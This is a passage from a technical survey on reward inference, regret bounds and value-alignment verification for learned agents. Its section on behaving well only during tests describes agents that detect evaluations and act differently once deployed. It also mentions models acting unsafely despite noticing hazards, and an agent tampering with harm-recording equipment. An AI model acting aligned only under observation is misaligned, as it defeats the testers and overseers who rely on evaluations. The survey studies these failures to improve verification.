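where θ̂ is the inferred parameter and θ* the true one. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error. The condition excludes people for whom an action first becomes less attractive as some reward rises and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates it.

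In the route example the condition holds, but κ is tiny if r can be large. With β = 0.5, the curvature of the log-probability of taking Long is 0.2 at r = 2 but only 4 × 10⁻⁸ at r = 20, because the person almost never takes Short when r is that high. If r can be as high as 20, the factor 2/κ is about 50 million. A divergence of just 0.001 would then allow a squared error of about 48,000, although r can't be off by more than 19, which is a squared error of 361.

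Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that particular biases cause. If the person's beliefs about the transition probabilities are wrong by at most Δ in any state, the divergence is at most 2|A|R_max Δ/(1 − γ)², where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest reward. With four actions, R_max = 1, γ = 0.9 and Δ = 0.1, the formula gives 80, although the divergence in such a task can't exceed about 21. These formulas are evidence that errors stay in proportion to the bias, but they are too loose to use for correcting a bound.

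Hong and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging. They simulated people who underestimated random slips, were short-sighted or were still learning the task, in three gridworlds and a moon-landing game. They also recorded ten real people playing the game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. In every case, the reward estimate improved as the assumed model came closer to the actual behaviour. However, each task had only one unknown parameter, and they measured the distance between parameters rather than regret. In the route example, r = 2 and r = 6 lead to different routes, even though they are closer together than r = 20 and r = 40, which lead to the same route.

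### Which mistakes a learner can tolerate

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask when a learner with unlimited data and a wrong model still gets the right answer. A learner that assumes perfect choices can't tolerate any deviation. One that assumes Boltzmann rationality still finds the correct optimal policies if the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often. It ranks all policies correctly only if the person is Boltzmann-rational, though its value of β can be wrong.

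The tolerance for a wrong β comes from the formula, which uses only the product of β and the action values. Villin and colleagues noted in November 2026 that a person whose β differs from the assumed one behaves exactly like a person with the assumed β and a rescaled reward. In their setting, the demonstrator's resulting shortfall grows with the square of the mismatch, so a small mismatch causes only a small shortfall.

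But rescaling the reward also rescales the regret. If the person has r = 20 and β = 0.05, Short is worse than Long by 34. An analyst who assumes β = 0.5 and has unlimited data would put the difference at 3.4. The robot would take the right route, but the bound on Short's regret would be ten times too low.

Fixing the scale in advance, as regret bounds require, doesn't solve the problem. If the penalty for a white cell is fixed at 1, the analyst must set r to 4.7 to get a difference of 3.4. That gives the right answer on this floor, but on another floor, where the robot must choose between one red cell and ten white ones, it would wrongly cross the red one. Skalse and Abate's result requires some permitted reward to reproduce the observed behaviour exactly, and once the scale is fixed, no such reward may exist. Villin and colleagues similarly require the rescaled reward to stay within their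 size limit.

Brown and Niekum's noisy demonstrator shows that the tolerance does little to make a bound hold. The demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best one most often, so it meets the condition for finding the correct optimal policies. The bounds with β = 50 still failed because they depend on how much worse the other policies are. The limited data and the use of rewards with only eight features and a fixed scale also contributed.

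A wrong discount factor is more serious in theory. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, ignoring differences, such as scale, that never affect how policies rank. They prove that if the assumed discount factor differs at all from the person's, the distance can reach 0.5, which they describe as nearly unrelated rewards. This happens because of potential shaping, which adds γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward and has no effect on a person with discount factor γ₁. At a different discount factor γ₂, it leaves an extra reward of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) at each step, and Φ can be arbitrarily large. Slightly wrong transition probabilities can also produce a distance of 0.5.

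They also prove that tiny changes in the observed policy can lead to almost the largest possible distance. Part of this sensitivity is harmless. People with r = 2.99 and r = 3.01 behave almost identically and prefer opposite routes, but choosing the wrong one lowers their reward by only 0.02. The sensitivity is harmful when people choose so unreliably that their behaviour barely reflects large differences in reward. With β = 0.001, even a person with r = 20 takes Short 49% of the time.

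Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that a single reward fits the data best and for not examining when strong log-concavity holds. But the two sets of results are compatible. Skalse and Abate's worst cases mostly need a reward that can take any value in any state or transition, while Hong and colleagues' experiments let one parameter vary. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the rewards may remove some worst cases, but that this helps only if the true reward is among those that remain. Most of the bounds covered here use a short list of features, which rules out most shaping but may miss a feature of the true reward.

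### Estimating β

The natural remedy for a wrong β is to estimate it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that this requires a calibration reward, because otherwise β can't be separated from the size of the reward. Ghosal and colleagues therefore gave people known rewards to act on before asking about the unknown reward. They used four calibration rewards, with five pieces of feedback for each. In simulation, the fitted β did about as well as the true β, and they report that fitting also helped with real people and with systematic biases.

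Choices whose stakes the analyst already knows can serve the same purpose. On the robot's floor, a choice between a path of four white cells and a path of eight doesn't depend on r. The person takes the shorter path 88% of the time with β = 0.5, but only 55% of the time with β = 0.05. This works if the person is equally reliable in both kinds of choice, which isn't guaranteed. Ghosal and colleagues expect people to be more reliable when comparing two trajectories than when demonstrating one, and recommend a separate β for each type of feedback.

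A calibration reward also has to penalize falls heavily enough. Suppose the experimenter tells the overconfident person that the penalty for a fall is 200. They still take Short 73% of the time, although it is worse by 34. No positive β fits this, so the best estimate is zero, and the robot learns to ignore the person's choices. But if the experimenter sets the penalty at 10, Short is better, and the person takes it 95% of the time. The estimate of β is then 0.73, higher than the person's actual 0.5, so the robot becomes more confident in the choices that mislead it.

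### Noticing that no reward fits

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use β to detect when no candidate reward explains what the person does. Their robot keeps a joint posterior over β and the reward parameters. If some candidate explains the person's behavior, the inferred β is high. If none does, the person appears to act at random under every candidate, so the inferred β is low and the robot gives the person's input less influence. In one example, a person keeps pushing a robot arm down so that it carries a cup close to the table, but the robot has no feature for height above the table. An ordinary posterior would treat each push as evidence about the features the robot does have.

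The alarm works only if the person's behaviour looks inconsistent. If the glass cabinet is beside Long on every trip, r = 1 explains the data well and β comes out high. The robot also has to see trips without the cabinet, when the person almost never takes Short. Among the four candidates, only a β close to zero can then explain both kinds of trip.

A richer set of candidate rewards can silence the alarm again. If the analyst adds r = 3, under which both routes cost the same, the robot can explain the mixture of trips by indifference. Bobu and colleagues note that the more flexible the set of rewards, the more easily a missing feature is mistaken for slight noise, and the more varied the human input has to be before no reward fits. They tested the method only on motion planning with a few features. No such alarm can detect the overconfident person on the slippery floor, because that person's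 behaviour fits r = 2 perfectly.

### Learning the model of the person from examples

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) doesn't assume any model of behaviour. It trains a network to predict rewards from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with the reward behind each one. One part of the network condenses a set of trajectories into a description of the task, and another uses that description to predict the reward of any state.

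In simulated robot-arm tasks, the network learned from 1,280 tasks, with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 labelled states for each. In one test, the demonstrations were only gestures, in which the arm reached towards the place where an object should go but never picked anything up. Agents trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for agents trained on the true rewards. Standard imitation methods made no progress. In another test, the arm circled a wrong position. The method still scored 93% on the simpler reaching task, but the score fell to 50% with only 80 tasks and 100 labelled states for each. When the labelled states didn't cover everywhere a policy might go, the network sometimes produced rewards that an agent could hack.

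Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, the prediction approaches the posterior mean of the reward. The result holds only if people behave the same way in training and in use. If the training examples included overconfident people with r = 20 and careful ones with r = 2 in realistic proportions, the prediction would take both into account. However, to bound the VaR or CVaR, the network would have to predict the distribution of a policy's return or regret, not just the average reward.

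### Making the posterior less confident

Analysts can also weaken the evidence on purpose. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power t between 0 and 1:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R)ᵗ · P(R)

With t = 0.1, ten choices count as much as one. We could instead assume that the person makes an error with some fixed probability, however high the stakes, an option the survey on human feedback also mentions. If 10% of choices between two routes are random, every choice has a probability of at least 5% under every reward, so no single mistake can practically rule out the true reward. With a rate of 20%, this model would be right for Brown and Niekum's noisy demonstrator.

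For the overconfident person, who took Short on seven of ten trips, these options give the following results:

| Method | Posterior probability of r = 20 | VaR of Short's regret, α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard posterior, β = 0.5 | Practically zero | 0 |
| 10% of choices random | 3 in 100 million | 0 |
| Tempered, t = 0.1 | Less than 1 in a million | 6 |
| β = 0, from calibration with severe falls | 5% | 34 |

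The true regret is 34, so only the last bound holds, and only because the robot has discarded the evidence. Allowing for random errors protects against occasional slips, but not against a mistake that the person makes on most trips. Tempering with a fixed t only delays the failure, because it multiplies every log-likelihood by the same factor and the posterior still settles on the same wrong reward, ten times more slowly.

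### Testing the bound on people

Each of these remedies can fail without any sign in the data, so the most direct check is to test the whole procedure on people whose reward the analyst knows. The experimenter assigns each person a reward, for example by paying them according to it, and collects their demonstrations. The analyst computes the bound without using the assigned reward, then compares the bound with the policy's true regret. The bound's coverage is the share of people for whom it holds.

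Brown and Niekum's accuracy figures are coverage rates of this kind, but for simulated demonstrators. A test with people needs more participants than most user studies have. Even if the bound holds for every participant, the test needs 59 of them to show with 95% confidence that the bound fails for fewer than 5% of people, by the same calculation that gives the smallest usable sample of rewards. A study with ten participants, like Hong and colleagues' moon-landing study, could rule out only failure rates above 26%. Collecting more demonstrations from each person doesn't replace recruiting more people, because one person's biases affect all of their demonstrations.

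The test should also check severe rewards separately, since the bound could hold for 95% of people overall and still fail for everyone with r = 20. Testing each of the four values of r to the same standard would take 236 people.

Even then, the result applies to people pursuing an assigned reward. Someone who loses points for a simulated fall may be more careless, or more calculating, than someone who could really get hurt. Schwarzer and colleagues' method also assumes that people behave the same way in the experiment and in use. An experimenter can make this assumption more plausible by matching the task, interface and stakes of the intended use, but can't confirm it while the person's own reward is unknown.

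## Verifying an agent's values with a few test questions

The bounds so far all start from incomplete evidence about the reward. But sometimes a tester knows the intended reward, or can at least express it through choices, and wants to find out whether a finished agent pursues it. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) look for a short list of questions that a tester can put to any agent, like a driving test.

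They call a policy π ε-aligned with the tester's reward R if its regret under R is at most ε from every state:

V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state s

Exact alignment means ε = 0. The aim is to use as few questions as possible while limiting how often a misaligned robot passes (false positives) and how often an aligned one fails (false negatives). The tester needs only a pass-or-fail result, so the test can be shorter than the series of questions a robot asks to learn a reward.

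Most of the theory assumes that the robot is rational, meaning that every action it takes is optimal under some reward R′ of its own. It also assumes that R and R′ are weighted sums of the same features. The tester then only has to check whether the robot's weights w′ lie in the right region.

### Turning choices into a test

Suppose the tester knows that r = 6 and that every trip starts at one of four forks. Let w₁ be the robot's weight for white cells and w₂ its weight for red cells.

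| Fork | Tester's choice | Condition on the robot's weights | If w₁ = −1 | Cost of the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short or Long | Long | 6w₁ − 2w₂ > 0 | r > 3 | 6 |
| One red cell or ten white | One red | −10w₁ + w₂ > 0 | r < 10 | 4 |
| One white cell or one red | One white | w₁ − w₂ > 0 | r > 1 | 5 |
| Four white cells or eight | Four | −4w₁ > 0 | Always true | 4 |

Each condition comes from subtracting the feature counts of the worse option from those of the better one. For the first fork, this gives (8, 0) − (2, 2) = (6, −2). The weights that satisfy a condition form a half-space or, with two features, everything on one side of a line through the origin.

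Two of the four conditions are redundant. To check the third, the tester drops it and uses linear programming to find the smallest value of w₁ − w₂ that the other conditions allow. The smallest value is 0, so the other conditions already rule out negative values. The fourth is redundant for the same reason. The first is necessary because without it the weights (−1, −2) would pass, even though they make 6w₁ − 2w₂ equal to −2. The second is also necessary, because without it (−1, −20) would pass.

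The finished test therefore has two questions: Short or Long, and one red cell or ten white ones. A robot with any r between 3 and 10 passes, since it makes all four choices correctly. If the tester accepts a loss of up to ε = 5, the first question is enough, because no other wrong choice causes a loss of more than 5.

In a larger MDP, there is one half-space for every state s, best action a and worse action b:

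w′ · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

Here Φ(s, a) denotes the feature counts from taking a in s and then following the tester's optimal policy. Brown and colleagues prove that a rational robot whose weights satisfy all these conditions is exactly aligned. No single departure from the tester's policy would increase the robot's return, so that policy is also optimal for the robot. The actions the tester rejects are strictly worse under the robot's reward too, so the robot never takes them. The inequality has to be strict because a robot with r = 3 is indifferent between Short and Long and might take either, and a robot with weights (0, 0) could do anything.

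The proof has a gap when the tester is indifferent between two actions. Suppose the first fork leads either across five white cells or to a second fork, which leads across six white cells or one red. With r = 6, the tester is indifferent at the second fork and prefers the five white cells at the first. If the tester's policy takes the six white cells at the second fork, the only condition is that five white cells are better than six. A robot with r = 4 satisfies this condition but goes to the red cell and loses 1. Repeating the calculation for each of the tester's optimal policies fixes this, in this example by adding a question that compares five white cells with one red.

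### Which questions to ask

The number of questions needed depends on what the robot can report. In the table, k is the number of features and d is the largest number of states one action can lead to.

| What the tester asks for | Questions needed for exact alignment | On the robot's floor |
|---|---|---|
| Reward weights | 1 | 1 |
| Rewards of single states | At most k | 2 |
| Values of states and actions | At most k(d + 1) | 4 |
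| Preferences between trajectories | One per necessary half-space | 2 |
| Actions | No finite number is enough | – |

The tester can calculate the weights from the rewards of single states by solving a set of linear equations, and can calculate rewards from values with the same subtraction that ValueWalk uses. If the tester asks for preferences between randomly generated trajectories instead of chosen ones, the number of preferences needed grows only logarithmically with the required precision. A rational robot that answers truthfully can't pass any of the first four kinds of test by luck.

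Actions are different because a policy may be random. A robot that sometimes takes Short can still choose Long every time the tester asks. As with sampled rewards, 59 correct choices give 95% confidence that the robot takes Short less than 5% of the time and so has an expected loss below 0.3 at this fork. Repeated questions can support ε-alignment, but without the rationality assumption the tester would have to repeat them in every state.

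### Testing a black box

Often the tester can only observe what the robot does. Finding the shortest reliable test is then intractable, since it would require listing the possible misaligned policies and searching through sets of states that expose them. Brown and colleagues compare three quicker methods, each of which checks whether the robot's action in certain states is optimal for the tester:

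- Critical states: ask wherever the best action beats the average action by more than a threshold t.
- SCOT: find a few trajectories that would teach the tester's reward to an IRL algorithm, then ask what the robot would do in each state along them.
- ARP-bb: ask only in the states that produced the necessary half-spaces.

At the four forks, the best action beats the average by 3, 2, 2.5 and 2. With a threshold of t = 2.2, the critical-states method selects the first and third forks, and a robot with r = 20 passes even though it would cross ten white cells to avoid one red. With t below 2, the tester asks about all four forks. ARP-bb selects exactly the two that matter. In longer tasks, ARP-bb can still pass a misaligned robot, because the robot may take the right first step but plan to continue differently.

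One of the test gridworlds is an island where the goal is worth 50, each white cell −1 and each water cell −50. Two preference questions are enough to verify any rational robot: whether it prefers reaching the goal to visiting more white cells, and whether it prefers white cells to water. ARP-bb also uses two questions. SCOT tests the robot along a whole trajectory near the water, including several redundant states, and the critical-states method uses many more redundant questions.

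Brown and colleagues then generated 50 random grids for each combination of grid size and number of features, and tested robots with randomly drawn rewards. Asking for weights or preferences produced no false positives, and SCOT produced them only occasionally. ARP-bb used fewer questions but passed more misaligned robots. With t = 0.2, the critical-states test became longer as the grid grew, even when the reward was no more complex, while the length of the ARP-bb test depended on the number of features. Higher thresholds shortened the critical-states test but produced many more false positives.

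### When the tester's reward is known only through preferences

If a person can only compare trajectories, the program uses their answers to compute a posterior over their reward weights, as in Bayesian REX. To turn the same answers into a test, it first removes duplicate questions, then questions where the two trajectories differ by less than ε under the posterior mean reward, and finally questions whose half-space constraints on the weights are implied by the others. A robot passes if it agrees with the person on every remaining question.

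The second step can remove an important question. With the original four-reward posterior and ε = 1, it would drop the choice between Short and Long because their mean returns differ by only 0.6. Yet under each of the four rewards, the worse route returns at least 2 less than the better one. The mean difference is small only because Short is better under some rewards and Long is better under others. When the person's values are this uncertain, a posterior bound on regret is more informative than a passed test.

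The test can also be too strict. Many questions compare two bad trajectories, and a robot that would never choose either may fail for ranking them differently. When Brown and colleagues generated extra random questions and answered them with the posterior mean reward, almost no robot passed.

The main experiment uses a driving simulator with continuous states and a simulated person. The best tests were 100% accurate, and one of these needed only six of the 100 questions the person had answered. Going beyond 50 answers hardly improved accuracy. However, a robot counted as truly aligned if it agreed with the simulated person on all the relevant questions from a pool of more than 1,000. The result shows that a short test can predict the outcome of a much longer one of the same kind. The experiment doesn't measure the regret of the robots that pass.

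In a pilot study using the researchers' own preferences, accuracy peaked at 72% on a set of rewards chosen so that about half were aligned. Raising ε to about 1 removed unreliable questions and reduced false negatives, but raising it further let too many misaligned robots pass. The researchers labelled a reward aligned if one optimal trajectory for it looked reasonable, and acknowledge that such a reward could still produce bad behaviour elsewhere.

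### Two environments that cover all others

A robot that passes an alignment test in one environment may fail in another. Brown and colleagues prove that a tester who can build any environment needs only two test environments to check whether a rational robot is aligned in all of them. The proof assumes that the reward depends only on the state, but the reward needn't be linear in known features.

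The first step is to rescale the reward so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. On the robot's floor with r = 6 and an original goal reward of 0, the rescaled values are 1 for the goal, 0 for a red cell and 0.833 for a white cell. In both test environments, the robot can either stay where it is forever or take a gamble that leads to the goal with probability p and otherwise to a red cell. On a white cell, it should prefer to stay if p is below 0.833 and to gamble if p is above 0.833.

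The tester sets p too low by ε(1 − γ)/2 in one environment and too high by the same amount in the other. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, this margin is 0.05, so the two probabilities are 0.783 and 0.883. If a robot stays in the first environment and gambles in the second, its r must be between 4.6 and 8.6.

At γ = 0.9, an error of 0.05 per step adds up to at most 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5. The robot may overvalue its own policy and undervalue the best one, each by up to 0.5, so its regret is at most 1. This bound holds for any actions, transitions and starting states, and for any discount factor up to 0.9. At γ = 0.99, the same answers guarantee only that the regret is at most 10.

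Each of the two "questions" requires the robot's complete policy, so on a large floor the tester needs thousands of individual answers. Amin and Singh's method for learning the reward needs a number of such policies that grows logarithmically with the number of states. The test also rejects some good robots, such as one with r = 9, whose regret at γ = 0.9 could never exceed 0.56. A robot that is indifferent to everything could pass by chance, so the proof has to exclude it.

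### What if the robot isn't rational?

A few answers can predict an agent's behaviour everywhere else only if the agent is rational. A trained robot may have the right reward but a poor policy. With r = 6, it would answer both questions about the forks correctly but might still take Short because training ended too early. Asking for actions would reveal this, but only in the states the tester checks.

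In a small task, the tester can avoid the assumption by reading the robot's action probabilities in every state and checking that it takes only optimal actions. *Policy Testing in Markov Decision Processes* (Ariu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where the tester knows the policy and the reward but not the transition probabilities. Its algorithm samples transitions from a simulator until it can decide, with a chosen error probability, whether the policy's return exceeds a threshold. The test applies to any policy, rational or not, but only in the environment the simulator reproduces.

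### Answers that differ from actions

A robot's stated preferences may not match what it does. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested this with six models that process both text and images. Each of the 11 tasks combines a harmless instruction with a hazard in the scene. In one, the model is told to move a knife when the only free surface is a child's toy box. The test settings ranged from chat, where the models said what an imagined robot should do, to controlling a simulated robot arm one command at a time.

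| | Unsafe in chat | Unsafe when controlling the arm |
|---|---|---|
| All six models | 14% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 90% |

The three closed models showed no measurable increase. In chat, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was as safe as the two GPT models, so a test based on answers would have missed the difference between them. Most of the failures weren't due to ignorance of the hazard, since the models had flagged it before acting in 73% of unsafe episodes across all settings. A tester should therefore rely on actions in the intended setting wherever possible, even though they provide weaker guarantees in theory.

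### Behaving well only during the test

Even actions are misleading if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that no finite behavioural test can distinguish an aligned agent from one that acts identically throughout the test and differently elsewhere. In one example, a grid has a bridge over lava. All 1,000 test layouts have guardrails, but only half of the real ones do. An agent that takes the safe path when it sees guardrails and a shortcut through the lava otherwise would pass every test.

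This doesn't contradict the two-environment theorem, which assumes that the robot has one fixed reward. A robot violates that assumption if it acts on r = 6 when it sees guardrails and r = 1 when it sees none. But the theorem's environments, where a gamble can move the robot instantly to the goal, could hardly exist outside a simulator, so they would be easy to recognise.

Santos-Grueiro also gives an upper bound on how much an agent's behaviour can change between test and deployment. The probability of any action can differ by at most √(2I), where I is the information, in nats, that the agent's observations carry about whether it is in a test. For the guardrails, I is 0.22, so the bound is 0.66. The true maximum is 0.5, because half of the real layouts look like tests. The bound guarantees a difference of at most 5 percentage points only if I is at most 0.00125, which would require a test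 almost indistinguishable from real use.

Language models can often tell tests from real use. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites an experiment in which leading models classified transcripts as one or the other better than chance, though not as well as people. Evidence conflicts on whether this changes how they behave. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) cites 2025 experiments, by OpenAI with Apollo Research and by Anthropic, in which suppressing a model's awareness of being tested increased its misbehaviour. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study of open-weight models in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had little effect on their answers. Tests could also make a model look worse than it is, since it may behave badly because it realises that a simulation has no real consequences, as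 *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which a model mentioned being tested so often that an outside evaluator declined to assess its alignment.

### Is alignment undecidable?

Some recent papers argue that no general test of alignment can exist. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply Rice's theorem in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. By this theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. They add that the problem becomes decidable for a system that always halts and takes inputs of a fixed length. If inputs are L bits long, one could in principle check all 2^L of them. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static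 and Dynamic* that such a check covers only one fixed system, and its result may no longer hold once the system modifies itself.

These results don't rule out the tests in this section, which apply to a fixed robot with a known set of features. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) also accepts that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions.

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, proves that over an unbounded set of inputs, no procedure that runs in feasible time can both reject every misaligned system and accept every aligned one. Any two of these three properties are possible together. For language models with a fixed context length, the obstacle is the computation required, not undecidability.

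Agarwal's example shows that what a tester can learn from a few questions depends on what the tester can assume about the system. A system outputs 1 for every number between 0 and 1 that is above its threshold θ, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only in their outputs between those two values, so a tester who never asks about that interval can't tell them apart. But a tester who knows that the system follows a threshold rule can determine whether it is aligned by asking about 0.05, unless θ is exactly 0.05. The question about Short and Long works in the same way for a rational robot that dislikes white cells, because the answer shows whether r is above or below 3. If the system might follow some other rule, the tester can't infer anything about its outputs for other numbers from its output at 0.05.

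## Judging whether the guarantee is enough for deployment

In another version of Brown and Niekum's hospital example, the robot comes with a factory default policy for lifting an average patient, and the staff want to use it for a patient with a particular back injury. An experienced carer demonstrates how to lift this patient, and the robot computes a bound on the regret of its default policy. Even if the bound is low, the hospital has to decide whether that is enough to use the policy on this patient.

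### What a low bound covers

The bound limits expected regret, which is an average over chance events, the robot's random choices and its starting states. If a robot has nine equally likely starting cells and its regret is 9 from one of them and 0 from the rest, its average regret is only 1, even though one start in nine goes badly.

A separate bound for each starting state would reveal the bad cell, but it would still average over chance events. Suppose every red cell carries a 1% chance of a fall, and a fall is as bad for the owner as crossing 200 white cells. Then r = 2, so Short is the better route and its regret is zero. But Short crosses two red cells, so the robot falls on about 2% of its trips, or once every five days if it makes ten trips a day. A bound of zero can therefore be accurate even if accidents are regular, as long as the time saved outweighs them under the reward. Likewise,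 a regret of at most 1 allows an accident that lowers the return by 10,000 on one trip in 10,000.

The bound also measures the robot against the demonstrator's own priorities. If the carer values speed more than the patient's comfort, a robot that lifts the patient quickly and painfully can have zero regret. Someone other than the carer has to judge whether those priorities are acceptable.

To apply their method to a physical robot, Trinh and colleagues assume that the robot uses the same features as the demonstrator, translates the demonstrated states and actions correctly into its own, and can find a good policy for a given reward. They call these assumptions strong but common in the field. The calculation also relies on a model of the environment. If the robot's wheels slip so that it enters a red cell on one in ten trips by Long, and r = 20, Long returns −10 on average instead of −8,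 but a bound based on the original feature counts would not reflect the difference.

### Limiting the probability of harm

A regulator might prefer to limit the probability of a specified harm, such as a fall. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derive upper bounds on this kind of probability. They consider many theories of the world, each of which gives a probability that an action will cause harm, and use the highest probability among the theories that remain plausible. Averaging over the posterior could underestimate the probability of harm if the correct theory predicts harm but several others predict safety.

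To decide which theories remain plausible, they use a limit on how far the true theory's posterior probability can fall:

P( posterior of the true theory ever falls below δ × its prior ) ≤ δ

The proof uses 1 divided by the true theory's posterior probability. As data arrive, this number doesn't increase on average, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. In the same way, a gambler without an edge has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying a stake by 20.

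An analyst can therefore discard every theory whose posterior has fallen below δ times its prior and use the worst case among the rest. Bengio and colleagues use a slightly different rule, which keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a share α of the combined posterior of that theory and all more probable ones. The guarantee requires α to be below δ times the true theory's prior, which nobody knows.

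The same reasoning can protect people whom an ordinary posterior bound does not. In the earlier stopping example, the robot stopped with the wrong route for 9.3% of households with r = 6, because one mistaken trip by Short was enough to make it stop. With δ = 0.05, the robot would discard r = 6 only if the posterior probability of that value fell from the prior of 10% to below 0.5%. A first trip by Short lowers it to 0.66%, so the robot would have to keep asking. However many trips it observed, the robot would discard the true value for at most 5% of these households.

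This protection requires the true theory to be on the list with a positive prior. For a robot learning from people, a theory includes a model of how they choose, so the overconfident person on the slippery floor would still mislead it. The forum post *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* identifies this requirement, and the requirement that the theories be countable, as the topics for further work. Countability matters for reward learning because weights usually vary continuously, so each exact set of weights has a prior probability of zero. The rule then discards nothing unless the analyst first groups similar rewards.

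Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on an agent that chooses among ten actions with unknown rewards. An episode lasts up to 25 steps, but ends early in an "explosion" if any reward is too high. Even a guardrail with access to the true probabilities allowed many explosions when the limit was 10% per action. A 10% risk on each of 25 actions gives a 93% chance of an explosion, so a reviewer needs a limit for the whole period of use, not just for each action.

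With a small α, the cautious guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With a large α, it usually underestimated the danger of actions whose true risk was 50%. At intermediate values, it did about as well as averaging over the posterior.

Bengio and colleagues also list unsolved practical problems, including how to compute the posterior and how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in a learned risk estimate. Another problem is that as long as the recording equipment works, no data can distinguish the theory "harm occurred" from the theory "the equipment recorded harm". A cautious rule that keeps both theories could block a first attempt to tamper with the equipment if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

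### How 95% compares with a safety standard

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that AI systems as critical to safety as aircraft or nuclear power plants should meet standards at least as strict. They note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

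IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four levels of reliability. For a safety function that is needed about once a year or less, such as an emergency shutdown, the average probability that it fails when needed must be below 1 in 10 at the lowest level and below 1 in 10,000 at the highest. A failure probability of 5% would qualify only for the lowest level.

However, a failure probability in this standard applies to each use of a device, whereas the 5% is the probability that the bound itself is wrong. An emergency valve with a 5% failure probability fails about one time in 20. If a bound on the robot's regret is wrong because its owner has r = 20, the robot takes the wrong route on every trip.

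An analyst can easily ask for a stricter percentage. To bound the regret at α = 0.9999 with 95% confidence, the smallest usable sample is

N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956 independent rewards

At the speed reported for ValueWalk on a grid with 144 states, this would take about six and a half hours.

But the prior then largely determines the answer. Suppose an analyst believes only that r is as likely to be above 1 as below it. Two priors that fit this belief give the following results for Short, with a white cell costing 1:

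| Prior probability that r exceeds x | VaR of regret, α = 0.95 | VaR of regret, α = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(1 + x) | 32 | 19,992 |
| 1/2ˣ | 2.6 | 20.6 |

The results differ by a factor of 12 at 95% and by a factor of almost 1,000 at 99.99%. Demonstrations in which the person only avoids red do little to help show which result is right, and more samples would only give a more precise estimate of what the chosen prior implies.

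The guarantee also depends on the model of the person being right. If there is a 1% chance that this model is wrong, no calculation within it can support a claimed failure probability of 1 in 10,000. Testing such a claim on people with assigned rewards would take 29,956 participants with no failures.

### When someone can observe the reward

High-confidence off-policy evaluation, which inspired Brown and Niekum, uses recorded rewards, so it doesn't need the prior. It estimates the return of a new policy from trips made under an old one. To do this, it weights each recorded return by the probability of the recorded actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one.

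Suppose a robot has made 1,000 trips, choosing Short or Long by coin toss, and the owner has recorded the actual return of each. To evaluate a policy that always takes Short, the analyst doubles the returns of the Short trips, counts the Long trips as zero and averages all 1,000 values. If every return lies between −42 and 0, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% lower bound only 3.3 below this average. The analyst needs neither a prior over r nor a value for β. But the robot has already taken Short about 500 times, which may have caused the damage the owner wanted to avoid. The weights on the returns, here 2 and 0, can also become enormous in longer tasks. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 recorded actions, the weight is about a million.

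Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, also work with observed performance, for a policy that has to handle many different tasks. The tasks can differ in their rewards as well as their environments. The method has three steps:

1. Draw a random sample of tasks and run the policy several times in each.
2. Compute a lower confidence bound on the policy's average performance in each task.
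3. Count how many of these bounds fall below the required level, and convert the count into a lower limit on the share of all tasks in which the policy reaches that level.

The conversion allows for the possibility that some of the bounds in step 2 are wrong. With 250 tasks, 99.99% confidence in each bound and 99% confidence overall, the formula certifies about 94% of new tasks if none of the 250 bounds falls below the required level. In four simulated environments, the certified share never exceeded the share that Schnitzer and colleagues estimated from ten million runs per environment.

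If each household counts as a task, the certificate resembles a 95% bound on Short's return, but its percentage comes from a sample of households rather than from a prior. The sample has to represent the households the robot will serve, and the analyst has to observe the reward in each sampled household. Certifying 99.99% of households with 99% confidence would require a sample of at least 46,050, even if the analyst knew the policy's exact performance in each.

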